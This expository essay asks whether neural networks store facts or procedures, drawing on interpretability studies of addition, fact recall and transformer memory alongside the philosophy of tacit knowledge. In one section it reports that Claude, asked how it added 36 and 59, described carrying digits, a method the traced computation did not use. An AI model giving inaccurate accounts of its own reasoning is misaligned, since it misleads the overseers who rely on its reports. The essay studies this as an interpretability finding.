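"Get rid of" is another procedure, which calls a procedure for putting an object on the table, and so on down to moving the hand. SHRDLU could run these programs but not examine them, so when a user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid and the scene contained no example, it replied that it did not know. When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed, and replied that it couldn't.

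Winograd, however, could find the answer by reading his program, but nobody can do that with a trained network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that a model learns its own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable" to its developers. Researchers have to infer the procedure from the network's activity.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

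In 2025 Anthropic's researchers worked out one of these strategies in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million units called features. Only about 235 features are active at any one position in the text, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. To find out what each feature does, they tested the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

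To add 36 and 59, the model works on the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time, rather than adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens. For the size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. There is also a path of intermediate precision. The results combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

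The feature for the pair 6 and 9 is like one entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. Before a feature applies its threshold, it simply adds up the contributions of its inputs. If $s(x,y)$ is the total for the numbers $x$ and $y$, then

$$s(1,4)+s(2,3)=s(1,3)+s(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both terms on the left would be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. The network therefore can't go from two numbers to their sum in one step. It first has to recognise particular pairs.

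The substitute copies the original layers with an error of about 22%, so the researchers tested their account on the model itself. They reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6. The last-digit path collapsed, the path for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same logic 6 + 6 should have given 92. The account is therefore better at predicting which path an intervention disrupts than exactly which wrong answer the model gives.

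The same table entry is active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a list of astronomical observations where one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the feature helped the model predict an end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In (4 + 5) * 3, the model uses the sum as an intermediate result, and other features keep it from answering 9. McCarthy had expected facts, rather than procedures, to be reused in unforeseen ways like these.

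### Knowing how without knowing that

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method schools teach, but the researchers found no sign of it in the computation.

Claude can state the schoolbook rule for addition, but it does not follow that rule when it adds. Ryle denied that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first, and researchers can check that Claude adds without doing so. The psychologists Dienes and Perner, whom *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* discusses, hold that procedural knowledge contains only implicitly what a declarative version makes explicit. In this sense, the entry for 6 and 9 implicitly contains the rule "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Claude can write that sentence on request, but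 it does not consult it when it adds.

SHRDLU's account of itself was more reliable than Claude's. When asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, it replied "to get rid of it". It answered each further "why" with the next goal up, until it replied that the user had asked it to. These answers were correct because the program read them from a record it kept of its goals. According to the researchers, Claude learned to add and to explain addition by separate routes, and it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

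A model's explanations can be accurate, even if its explanation of the sum was not. When Claude wrote out a solution that required the square root of 0.64, the trace confirmed that it had worked it out from the square root of 64. But the way the model learned to add does not guarantee that its description will match the method it uses.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known earlier case of a procedure recovered from weights comes from a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer with one layer that learned addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2, except that the clock has 113 hours. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the two angles into one rotation. It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

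$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, each $k$ is a different speed at which the network goes round the circle, and $\alpha_k$ is how much that speed contributes to the score. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the correct answer. With one speed, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network used five speeds, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer. Removing those five reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

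Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the answers to the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, while still failing on the rest. The circular method of working out answers then formed gradually alongside the memorised ones. Training also penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. It was only then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, that the network suddenly began to get unseen pairs right.

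Networks that learn the same sums under different training settings can end up with different procedures, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

Modular multiplication was harder to interpret because the network appeared to use every speed at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this appearance came from analysing multiplication with tools suited to addition. The network first converts multiplication to addition, as a slide rule does. For example, dividing 3² = 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 3³ = 27 by 7 leaves 6. Modulo 7, 2 and 6 can therefore be multiplied by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 243. This leaves a remainder of 5, as does the direct product, 12.

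### Recall as a sum

We would expect arithmetic to involve procedures, so these cases only show that weights can hold some know-how. The procedural reading becomes more interesting if the recall of facts also looks like a procedure. *Summing Up the Facts* argues that it does, using the toy problem of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. A network could memorise which numbers are, or it could start the score for "yes" at −1.5, add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, and add another 1 if it is divisible by 3. Then 12 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 each score −0.5. Neither test is enough by itself, but the total is positive exactly when the number is divisible by 6.

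The researchers found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, when it completed prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Four kinds of component contributed to the answer at the final position:

- Some attention heads draw on the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this whatever the question is, and a head of this type still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
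- Others draw on the relation and promote many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Which countries they favour hardly depends on the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The feed-forward layers at the final position also promote many countries, with no special preference for the right one.

"Italy" ranks first because it is the word that the contributions have in common. Other facts about the subject and other countries also rank high among the model's predictions, which fits this account. A database that returned "Italy" would not rank "Rome" and "Spain" just below it. The researchers suggest that a model can combine several shallow mechanisms more easily than it can build one long chain of steps. They used a small set of prompts that they wrote by hand, but Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in an 18-layer model completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path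 led from the words about sport to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the probability of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

Additive recall weakens the comparison with reading a field from a record, but it still depends on stored information. The heads that draw on the Colosseum can promote "Italy" only because earlier layers have already added information about the Colosseum to the activations. The way the model combines its clues is procedural, but the link between the Colosseum and Italy still has to be stored.

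### Birthdays and gang members

The main objection to the procedural reading is that some information can't be worked out from a rule. The network that learned modular addition could discard its memorised answers because it had found a rule that produced them. The birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary biographies were random, so there was no rule to find. A model that gives the right date must have stored it somehow, and it is natural to call what it stored a fact.

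Proceduralists can accept all of this and still deny that the model contains a statement, as a network in the 1986 chapter illustrates. It holds the age group, education, marital status and occupation of 27 fictional members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. These details are arbitrary, like birthdays. The network has one unit for each man, connected to the units for his name and characteristics. These connected units raise one another's activity, while units for incompatible characteristics, such as "single" and "married", lower it. Activating the name "Lance" activates Lance's unit, which activates his characteristics through its connections, although the unit itself contains no description of him.

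The same connections also produce information that nobody put in. Activating "Jet" brings up "single", "in his 20s" and "junior high school". Each is true of nine of the fifteen Jets, though no Jet has all three. When McClelland and colleagues left out Lance's occupation, the units for the men most like him activated "burglar". The guess was correct, but the researchers note that nothing guarantees this. A database can mark an entry as missing or label a guess as a guess, but in this network a recalled occupation and a guessed one both appear as activity in the same unit.

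So a system can hold arbitrary facts without holding statements, though the facts may be more useful in one system than in another. The connections in the gang network run both ways, so it can go from Ken's name to his characteristics, or from "Shark" and "in his 20s" to Ken, the only man who fits. This gives it some of the flexibility that McCarthy expected from statements. But the lookups that *Summing Up the Facts* describes run only from subject to attribute.

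The reply may also be too broad. If any storage inside a working process counts as procedural, then no discovery about a network could count against the procedural reading, and even the sentences stored in the memory of Nilsson's robot would be procedural knowledge. Proceduralists need the stronger claim that the knowledge is inseparable from the machinery that uses it. That claim holds for the gang network, where the same connections store and retrieve the facts, but it holds less well for Garcia and colleagues' small transformer, which has an exchangeable layer of facts.

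## The case that the old distinction does not fit

Those who call a network's knowledge factual and those who call it know-how mostly agree that the knowledge is a part of the machine, but disagree about its form. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that it is a part of the machine, and their doubts began with ordinary programs. In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) recalled that the procedural-declarative controversy had "died for want of an issue", because everyone decided that the better form was whichever suited the programming job.

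### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, who helped write the Logic Theory Machine, started from how engineers describe computers. His address *The Knowledge Level* (1980) points out that the same machine can be described in terms of voltages, bits, or the symbols a program handles. Each level of description has its own vocabulary and laws, so a programmer can work without knowing about circuits.

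Newell proposed another level of description above the program. At this level, an observer lists a system's goals, the actions open to it and what it knows, then predicts its behaviour from a single law, the principle of rationality. Under this principle, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. In this account, knowledge is whatever the observer must attribute to the agent for the principle to yield its behaviour.

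On this definition, a data structure by itself is not knowledge. Newell's example is a chess position. A player who wants to win may need to know whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on. The board and the player are both finite, but an observer can't fix in advance which truths about the position the player might act on. No finite structure lists them all, so a process has to generate them from the structure as the player needs them. The knowledge therefore belongs to the structure and its processes together.

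Newell puts representations, such as sentences and procedures, at the symbol level, which he distinguishes from the knowledge level. Nilsson's box-painting robot shows how the two levels can differ. Before the robot derives that G17 is a box, the conclusion is missing at the symbol level, but the robot already knows it at the knowledge level, because Newell credits an agent with everything that follows from its sentences.

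Newell called the knowledge level a "radically incomplete" approximation, because nobody knows all the consequences of what they know. It works well for predicting that people can find their way to their own bedrooms, but poorly for predicting what they will know after a short look at some new axioms. Sometimes it gives no prediction. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess must signal her lover towards one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he would marry. Even with a complete account of what the princess knows and wants, we could not predict which door she chose.

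Newell presented the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out "dead wrong". Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* gives a usable test: a system is predictable at the knowledge level if the principle of rationality can predict its behaviour. Language models may fail this test if their answers depend on the wording of the question. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but answers "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". An observer who assumes the model knows the capital will predict the second answer wrongly, and one who assumes it doesn't will predict the first wrongly. "Hamburg" is not a plausible continuation either, so the error can't be explained by saying that the model's goal is only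 to continue text plausibly. If such cases were common, researchers would have to give up the knowledge level for these models and study their mechanism instead.

### The queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about a designer of chess programs who criticised a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the tendency emerged from processes that served other purposes, so the program contained neither a statement that it should get its queen out early nor a procedure for doing so.

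Cummins agreed that such descriptions are useful but asked what in the system makes them true, since the same habit could have quite different sources.

The order in which a program does things can carry information that its memory doesn't record. Suppose a chess program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare at the start of a game, the program will turn to the queen too soon. Cummins compares this to a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, though its memory contains no record of this.

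A chess program's tendency to bring out its queen may also come partly from outside the program. The program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit by drawing the queen out. Cummins compares this to directions that consist only of left turns, right turns and counted houses. The directions lead to a particular house, but nobody can work out where it is without following them, on the ground or on a map.

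Even if the program contains an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins denies that it knows or believes that it should do so. He argues that knowledge or belief requires a representation in the system that can serve as a premise in reasoning and be assessed against evidence. The program's record of the current position can play something like this role, but an instruction that the program merely executes can't.

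Cummins therefore rejected the common view that procedures and statements are two forms of the same knowledge. A novice may know that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, but has to work out from this that the plug needs checking. An expert has the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in", and just checks. The expert is faster, but the novice's fact also implies that unplugging a machine will stop it, which the expert's rule does not.

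Experiments could settle which description fits a trained network. If switching off one component stopped the early queen moves and left the rest of the play unchanged, Dennett's example would not describe that network. If the habit disappeared only when researchers changed something general, such as a tendency to play aggressively, the example would fit. The answer will probably differ between a network's habits.

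### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Everyday talk about beliefs seems to assume that each belief is a separate state with its own meaning, which can be gained or lost on its own and can play its own part in causing behaviour. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) called this assumption propositional modularity in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one he used.

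Ramsey and colleagues built a network that seemed to violate this assumption. Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. That makes 68 weights, plus five biases, which are constants added to the totals of the hidden and output units. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight a feature:

| Word | Code | Active units |
|---|---|---|
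| dogs | 11000011 | 4 |
| cats | 11001100 | 4 |
| fish | 11110000 | 4 |
| fur | 00001111 | 4 |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 |

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. No part of the trained network corresponded to any single proposition. Many weights and units contribute to each answer, and each weight helps with many propositions. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a given answer.

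They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". If the networks stored each proposition as a separate record, they would differ by one record, but the differences were "many and widespread", and none of them was the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, yet they share no feature of their weights and units that makes this so. Other training sets would produce any number of further networks that store this information without sharing such a feature. Psychology generalises about people who believe that dogs have fur, but a theory of such networks has no corresponding group to generalise about.

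Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs don't exist, just as caloric, the fluid that once explained heat, doesn't exist. They contrasted caloric with the planets, which are real even though Ptolemy was wrong about them. They did not argue that human memory does work this way, and thought it was too early to tell.

The toy network is a weaker example than it looks. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set, and the input codes in the table may explain how. Every feature of dogs and cats switches on at least four units, while every feature of fish switches on two. A network could therefore judge all sixteen propositions by checking whether the animal is a fish and roughly how many feature units are active. If the network learned this shortcut, nobody could locate "Dogs have fur"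 in its weights because it never needed to store that fact. A network could not use such a shortcut for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

### Replies to the 1990 argument

Some critics suggested that the network does store its propositions separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone looking at the memory could hardly say where the sentence is, yet the sentence can be erased on its own. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to show that one was likely.

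Others suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation. Each proposition produces its own pattern in Network A's hidden units, which take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 when the input is "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, while a pattern exists only as long as the network is processing that input. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, including when they weren't thinking about kangaroos.

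The belief might then be the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes. In a network like theirs, the same weights underlie the dispositions for the train and for the hotel, and they saw no way for one to be causally active without the other.

Another reply, close to Newell's, is that people claim nothing about inner wiring when they talk about beliefs in everyday life, so no discovery about wiring could refute what they say. But if no facts about inner causes lie behind this talk, it is hard to see what we are asking when we ask which belief led Clouseau to suspect the butler.

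Researchers can now test for the hidden code by experiment. Edits such as those of Meng and colleagues change one fact and leave most neighbouring facts unchanged, which is roughly what happens to Henry and his keys. Anthropic's researchers could also disrupt the path by which Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit of a sum while its estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. So it makes sense, at least in some networks, to ask which of two inner processes contributed to an answer. These results do not establish propositional modularity, since researchers have not shown that each fact has its own state. But they weaken the 1990 argument as applied to language models. The argument would be stronger again if attempts to remove single facts regularly damaged many unrelated ones, however carefully researchers chose the change.

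### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies, another philosopher writing in 1990, set a standard that is easier to meet than having separate beliefs. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the standard and applies it to transformers. It falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to one. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it holds a statement of the rule and consults it, as an expert system does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits. Conforming is a weak notion because the same behaviour fits many rules. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slitted pupils mean cat".

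The philosopher W. V. Quine had pressed this point against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers have unspoken knowledge of the grammar of their language. If speakers can't state the rules, what makes it true that they follow one set and not another that fits their speech equally well? Davies looked for the answer in the causes of behaviour. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it meets three conditions:

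1. Semantic description: its inputs and outputs stand for something.
2. Causal systematicity: where several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single inner mechanism is responsible for all of them.
3. Syntactic structure: the inputs that share this meaning also share a physical property, which brings that mechanism into play. ("Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here.)

Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might use one mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence separately. The answers would be the same either way, but an experiment can answer Quine's question by intervening on the network. Altering a shared mechanism would change the answer to every Eiffel Tower sentence, while altering one memorised sentence would change only the answer to that sentence.

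Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no exact property that could trigger the same mechanism each time. Budding replies that the condition doesn't require an exact match, only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations and so go through similar processing. Transformers begin with an embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers and gives words with similar meanings similar lists.

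Part of Davies's objection fails for a simpler reason. A transformer's embedding layer gives a token the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, apart from any information about its position, and context enters only through the attention layers. A repeated word therefore does have a shared property when it enters the network. Sentences that express one fact in different words are harder cases. Closeness between their representations is weak evidence that they depend on the same neurons, because in almost any network small changes in input usually make small changes in output.

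The argument then depends mostly on causal systematicity. Budding's evidence for it is that Meng and colleagues' edits carried over to rephrasings and mostly spared unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because a network may hold the same fact in several layers. An edit in one place could also add a signal strong enough to override several separate routes to the old answer. Removing the supposed mechanism would be a better test. If some wordings still produced the old answer, either the network would not have tacit knowledge of that fact in Davies's sense, or researchers would have found only part of the mechanism.

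Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. A speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and such a rule usually serves fewer purposes than a belief does. Budding also notes that tacit and explicit knowledge may differ only in how much work an observer must do to find the rule. In that case, better instruments could make a network's tacit knowledge explicit without changing its weights.

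### Explicitness as a matter of cost

In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is explicit to the extent that a system can use it with little work, whether or not a symbol for it is present. For example, a printed telephone directory contains both every person's number and every number's owner. Finding a person's number takes a few seconds, but finding a number's owner could take days because the directory is sorted by name. A person's number is therefore more explicit than a number's owner, though both are on the page.

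Statement and procedure can be treated as regions on a scale of how explicitly a system has information. For a transformer, one measure of this is how much computation it needs to get from the input to using the information. A model that can apply a fact at once has it more explicitly than a model that must first write out several intermediate steps.

Cummins's chess program shows that the computation needed to use information depends on the purpose. The program needs as little computation as possible to use the instruction to bring the queen out early when it is choosing a move, but the instruction is useless for every other purpose, such as judging whether early queen moves are wise. If being easy to use in one task were enough, every reflex would be perfectly explicit knowledge. We could instead measure the computation needed across many tasks, which brings Kirsh's proposal close to McCarthy's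 idea that facts are valuable because they serve purposes that nobody foresaw. This version of the proposal would fail, and the old distinction would fit after all, if a network's information fell into two clear groups, one easy to use for nearly everything and the other easy to use for a single task.

A network can have easy access to information without using it, and experimenters need a way to tell the difference. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an inner state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. For someone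 who uses the map only to find their way, it represents the streets and not the ink. If they used it only to soak up spilled milk, it would not represent the streets either.

These conditions don't require the state to be a sentence, and they leave open how the system uses it. Yetman imagines a traveller who holds a map the wrong way round and gets lost every time. This traveller uses a different procedure to read the same map. So researchers who claim that a network represents a city's streets should change the relevant state and check that the network's directions change to match. If the directions stayed the same or merely became garbled, the claim would lose its support.

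In 2024, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim divided knowledge differently. They granted language models "instrumental" knowledge, which a system gains by using next-word prediction as its instrument, and contrasted it with people's "worldly" knowledge, which involves structured models of how the world works. A language model might recover worldly knowledge to some degree, where a model of the world improves text prediction enough to justify the resources it uses. Either kind of knowledge could take the form of statements or procedures, so this division differs from the old one. It would lose much of its point if a network trained only to predict words handled unfamiliar tasks as flexibly as a person does, because the two labels would then describe how each had learned rather than a difference in what they knew.

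## Are facts and skills kept in different parts of the network?

Researchers can look for Nilsson's division between facts and the machinery for using them by changing one part of a trained network and measuring which abilities suffer. Psychologists study human memory in a similar way. Some patients with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text even though they don't remember practising it. Patients with a disorder of the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, can fail to learn a habit-like classification task even though they remember the training sessions. Either result alone might only mean that one task is harder than the other, but together they form a double dissociation, which suggests that the two kinds of memory rely at least partly on different parts of the brain.

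In November 2026, Peng and colleagues looked for a double dissociation in a transformer.

### Random sequences and graph search

The transformer had 25 million weights, and the researchers trained it only on artificial tasks, because nobody knows exactly what a model trained on ordinary text has already seen. They represented facts with 196,000 sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possible tokens. As in Morris and colleagues' experiment, a model can only memorise such sequences.

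The researchers used two ways of searching a graph, a set of points joined by lines, as examples of skills. The model reads a list of the lines, a start and a target, and writes out the lines that the search follows. Suppose lines join point 0 to points 1 and 2, point 1 to point 3, and point 2 to point 4, and the search goes from 0 to 3. Breadth-first search checks all the neighbours of 0 before going further, so it gives 0–1, 0–2, 1–3. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up, so it gives 0–1, 1–3. The researchers tested the model on new graphs of 32 points and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

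They first trained the whole network on both the sequences and breadth-first search. It searched 93% of new graphs correctly and memorised roughly as much as it could hold. They then trained copies of it on something new, either depth-first search or a fresh set of random sequences, and let only one part of each copy change. They split each attention layer into two parts: the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier position, and the value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between them. Each of these two parts had 4.2 million weights in total, while the feed-forward layers had 15.7 million, so they also ran a version that let only 4.2 million feed-forward weights change.

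| Part allowed to change | New search: accuracy | Old sequences kept | New sequences: bits per trained weight | Old search: single steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| Value-output | 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
| Feed-forward, all | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| Feed-forward, 4.2 million weights | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 59.5% |

Attention learned the new search best and the feed-forward layers learned the new sequences best, which is a double dissociation. The difference is one of degree, because every part could learn either task. When all their weights could change, the feed-forward layers came within a percentage point of attention on the new search.

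Retraining attention's value-output matrices on a search destroyed four-fifths of the old sequences, more than retraining the feed-forward layers did, which suggests that attention doesn't hold only skills. The query-key matrices learned the search equally well and kept 54% of the sequences. Learning new sequences reduced the accuracy of complete breadth-first searches to zero, whichever part the researchers retrained, so the last column shows accuracy on single steps, with the earlier steps supplied correctly.

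### Losing access to a memory

A memory can become useless even if the weights that store it don't change, as the matrix that linked sights to smells shows. The sight of the rose was (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the sight of the steak was (−1, +1, −1, +1). Suppose an earlier part of the network sends these patterns to the matrix, and training on another task makes that part swap the first two numbers. The rose now arrives as (−1, +1, −1, +1), the pattern for the steak, so the sight of a rose produces the smell of steak. The matrix still holds both associations, and undoing the swap would restore the correct smells.

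In a transformer, attention gathers the preceding tokens into the pattern that the feed-forward layers respond to. Peng and colleagues tested this account on a model trained only on random sequences. They reset the weights of one part of the model to new random values, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences, and tested it on the other nine-tenths. A random sequence can't be worked out from others, so anything the model recovered of those sequences must have survived in the parts they had not reset.

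When the set of sequences was small enough to fit in the query-key matrices alone, resetting the feed-forward layers left none of it recoverable. Resetting the query-key matrices left 42% recoverable, and resetting the value-output matrices left 35%. So the model stored the sequences mainly in the feed-forward layers even when there was room elsewhere. When the set filled three-quarters of the feed-forward layers' capacity, recovery after resetting either attention part fell below 5%. The researchers think this is because access to a larger memory is harder to rebuild from a small sample, but the drop is also consistent with some storage in attention. At the heaviest load, which exceeded the capacity of the whole model, attention did store a trace of the material, since 0.26% survived a reset of the feed-forward layers.

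The same method gave the opposite order for breadth-first search. All the models relearned it, fastest when their feed-forward layers had been reset and slowest when all their attention matrices had been reset.

The best evidence for the access account comes from mixing 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search. With this change, the value-output version kept 76% of the old material instead of 19%, the query-key version kept 80%, and the feed-forward version kept only 56%. Practising one random sequence teaches nothing about the content of another, so practising the 1% must have protected something that all the sequences share, such as the way attention encodes them.

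Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, separated the two parts more directly. They trained one-layer transformers on a set of random sequences of zeros and ones, then on a second set, which made the models forget the first. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance. Attention had apparently learned a general way to identify sequences. A simple classifier could identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading with more than 80% accuracy from the output of attention, but less than 50% from the output of the feed-forward layers. The new attention weights probably worked with the old feed-forward weights here, but not in the experiment with depth-first search, because the second set of sequences needed the same kind of encoding as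 the first.

Large models can also fail to recall facts stored in their weights. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that writing out some reasoning first lets models give correct answers that they practically never give when answering directly. Most of the gain came from better recall, not from splitting a question into steps. One cause was that bringing up related facts made the right one easier to recall. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

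### The same test on a language model

Peng and colleagues repeated the retraining experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. The skills were predicting a short program's output, turning a conversation into a request to a software service, and answering from a passage even when it contradicts what the model has learned. For the facts, they used about 15,000 questions with short answers.

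Retraining the query-key matrices gave 29.4% accuracy on predicting program output, and retraining the value-output matrices gave 29.2%, against 21.1% for the feed-forward layers. Retraining attention also worked better for the other two skills. But the feed-forward layers learned 92.2% of new facts, against 46.5% for all the attention matrices together and 1.0% for the query-key matrices. The researchers did not match the number of weights this time, so some of that gap may come from the feed-forward layers being larger.

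After training on program output, the model answered 67% of the factual questions it had originally got right if only its query-key matrices could change. The figure was 33% if only the value-output matrices could change, 7% if only the feed-forward layers could, and 5% if all these parts could. In the small transformer, by contrast, retraining the value-output matrices had done more damage than retraining the feed-forward layers. The researchers suggest that realistic tasks use some facts along the way, which keeps the model able to access facts but cannot restore those that training has overwritten. They did not test this explanation or repeat the reset experiments on Qwen.

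### Widely used and narrowly used weights

A different way to divide a network is to ask how many inputs depend on each piece of its weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this for the feed-forward layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, like the pieces in the rose-and-steak edit, and estimated the importance of each:

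$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{importance of piece }(i,j)=\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a pattern in the layer's input, and $\mu_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text produces it. $u_i$ is a pattern in the output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to it. The product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ estimates curvature, which is how sharply the average error over a lot of text rises when that piece changes. A piece used for one memorised passage may matter greatly for that passage but hardly affects the average.

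The researchers kept just enough of the most important pieces to make up at least 60% of the total and deleted the rest. For example, if the $\lambda$ values are 3 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 2 and 1, the four products are 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. The first piece makes up only half of the total, so they would keep the second too and delete the other two.

After this edit to three of the model's 32 layers, it could recite only 3.4% of a set of training passages that it had known almost perfectly. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The other abilities declined by very different amounts:

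| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed logic less than recall, as a separation of facts from skills would predict. But it harmed arithmetic, which is also a skill, more than recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may add the way Claude does, using entries such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which is useful for only a small share of inputs. Among facts, accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

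Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend on these pieces, which may include precise mechanisms as well as memorised answers. Whatever the explanation, the edit changed only feed-forward layers and still affected some skills differently from others, so those layers can't store only facts.

### Where facts and skills come from

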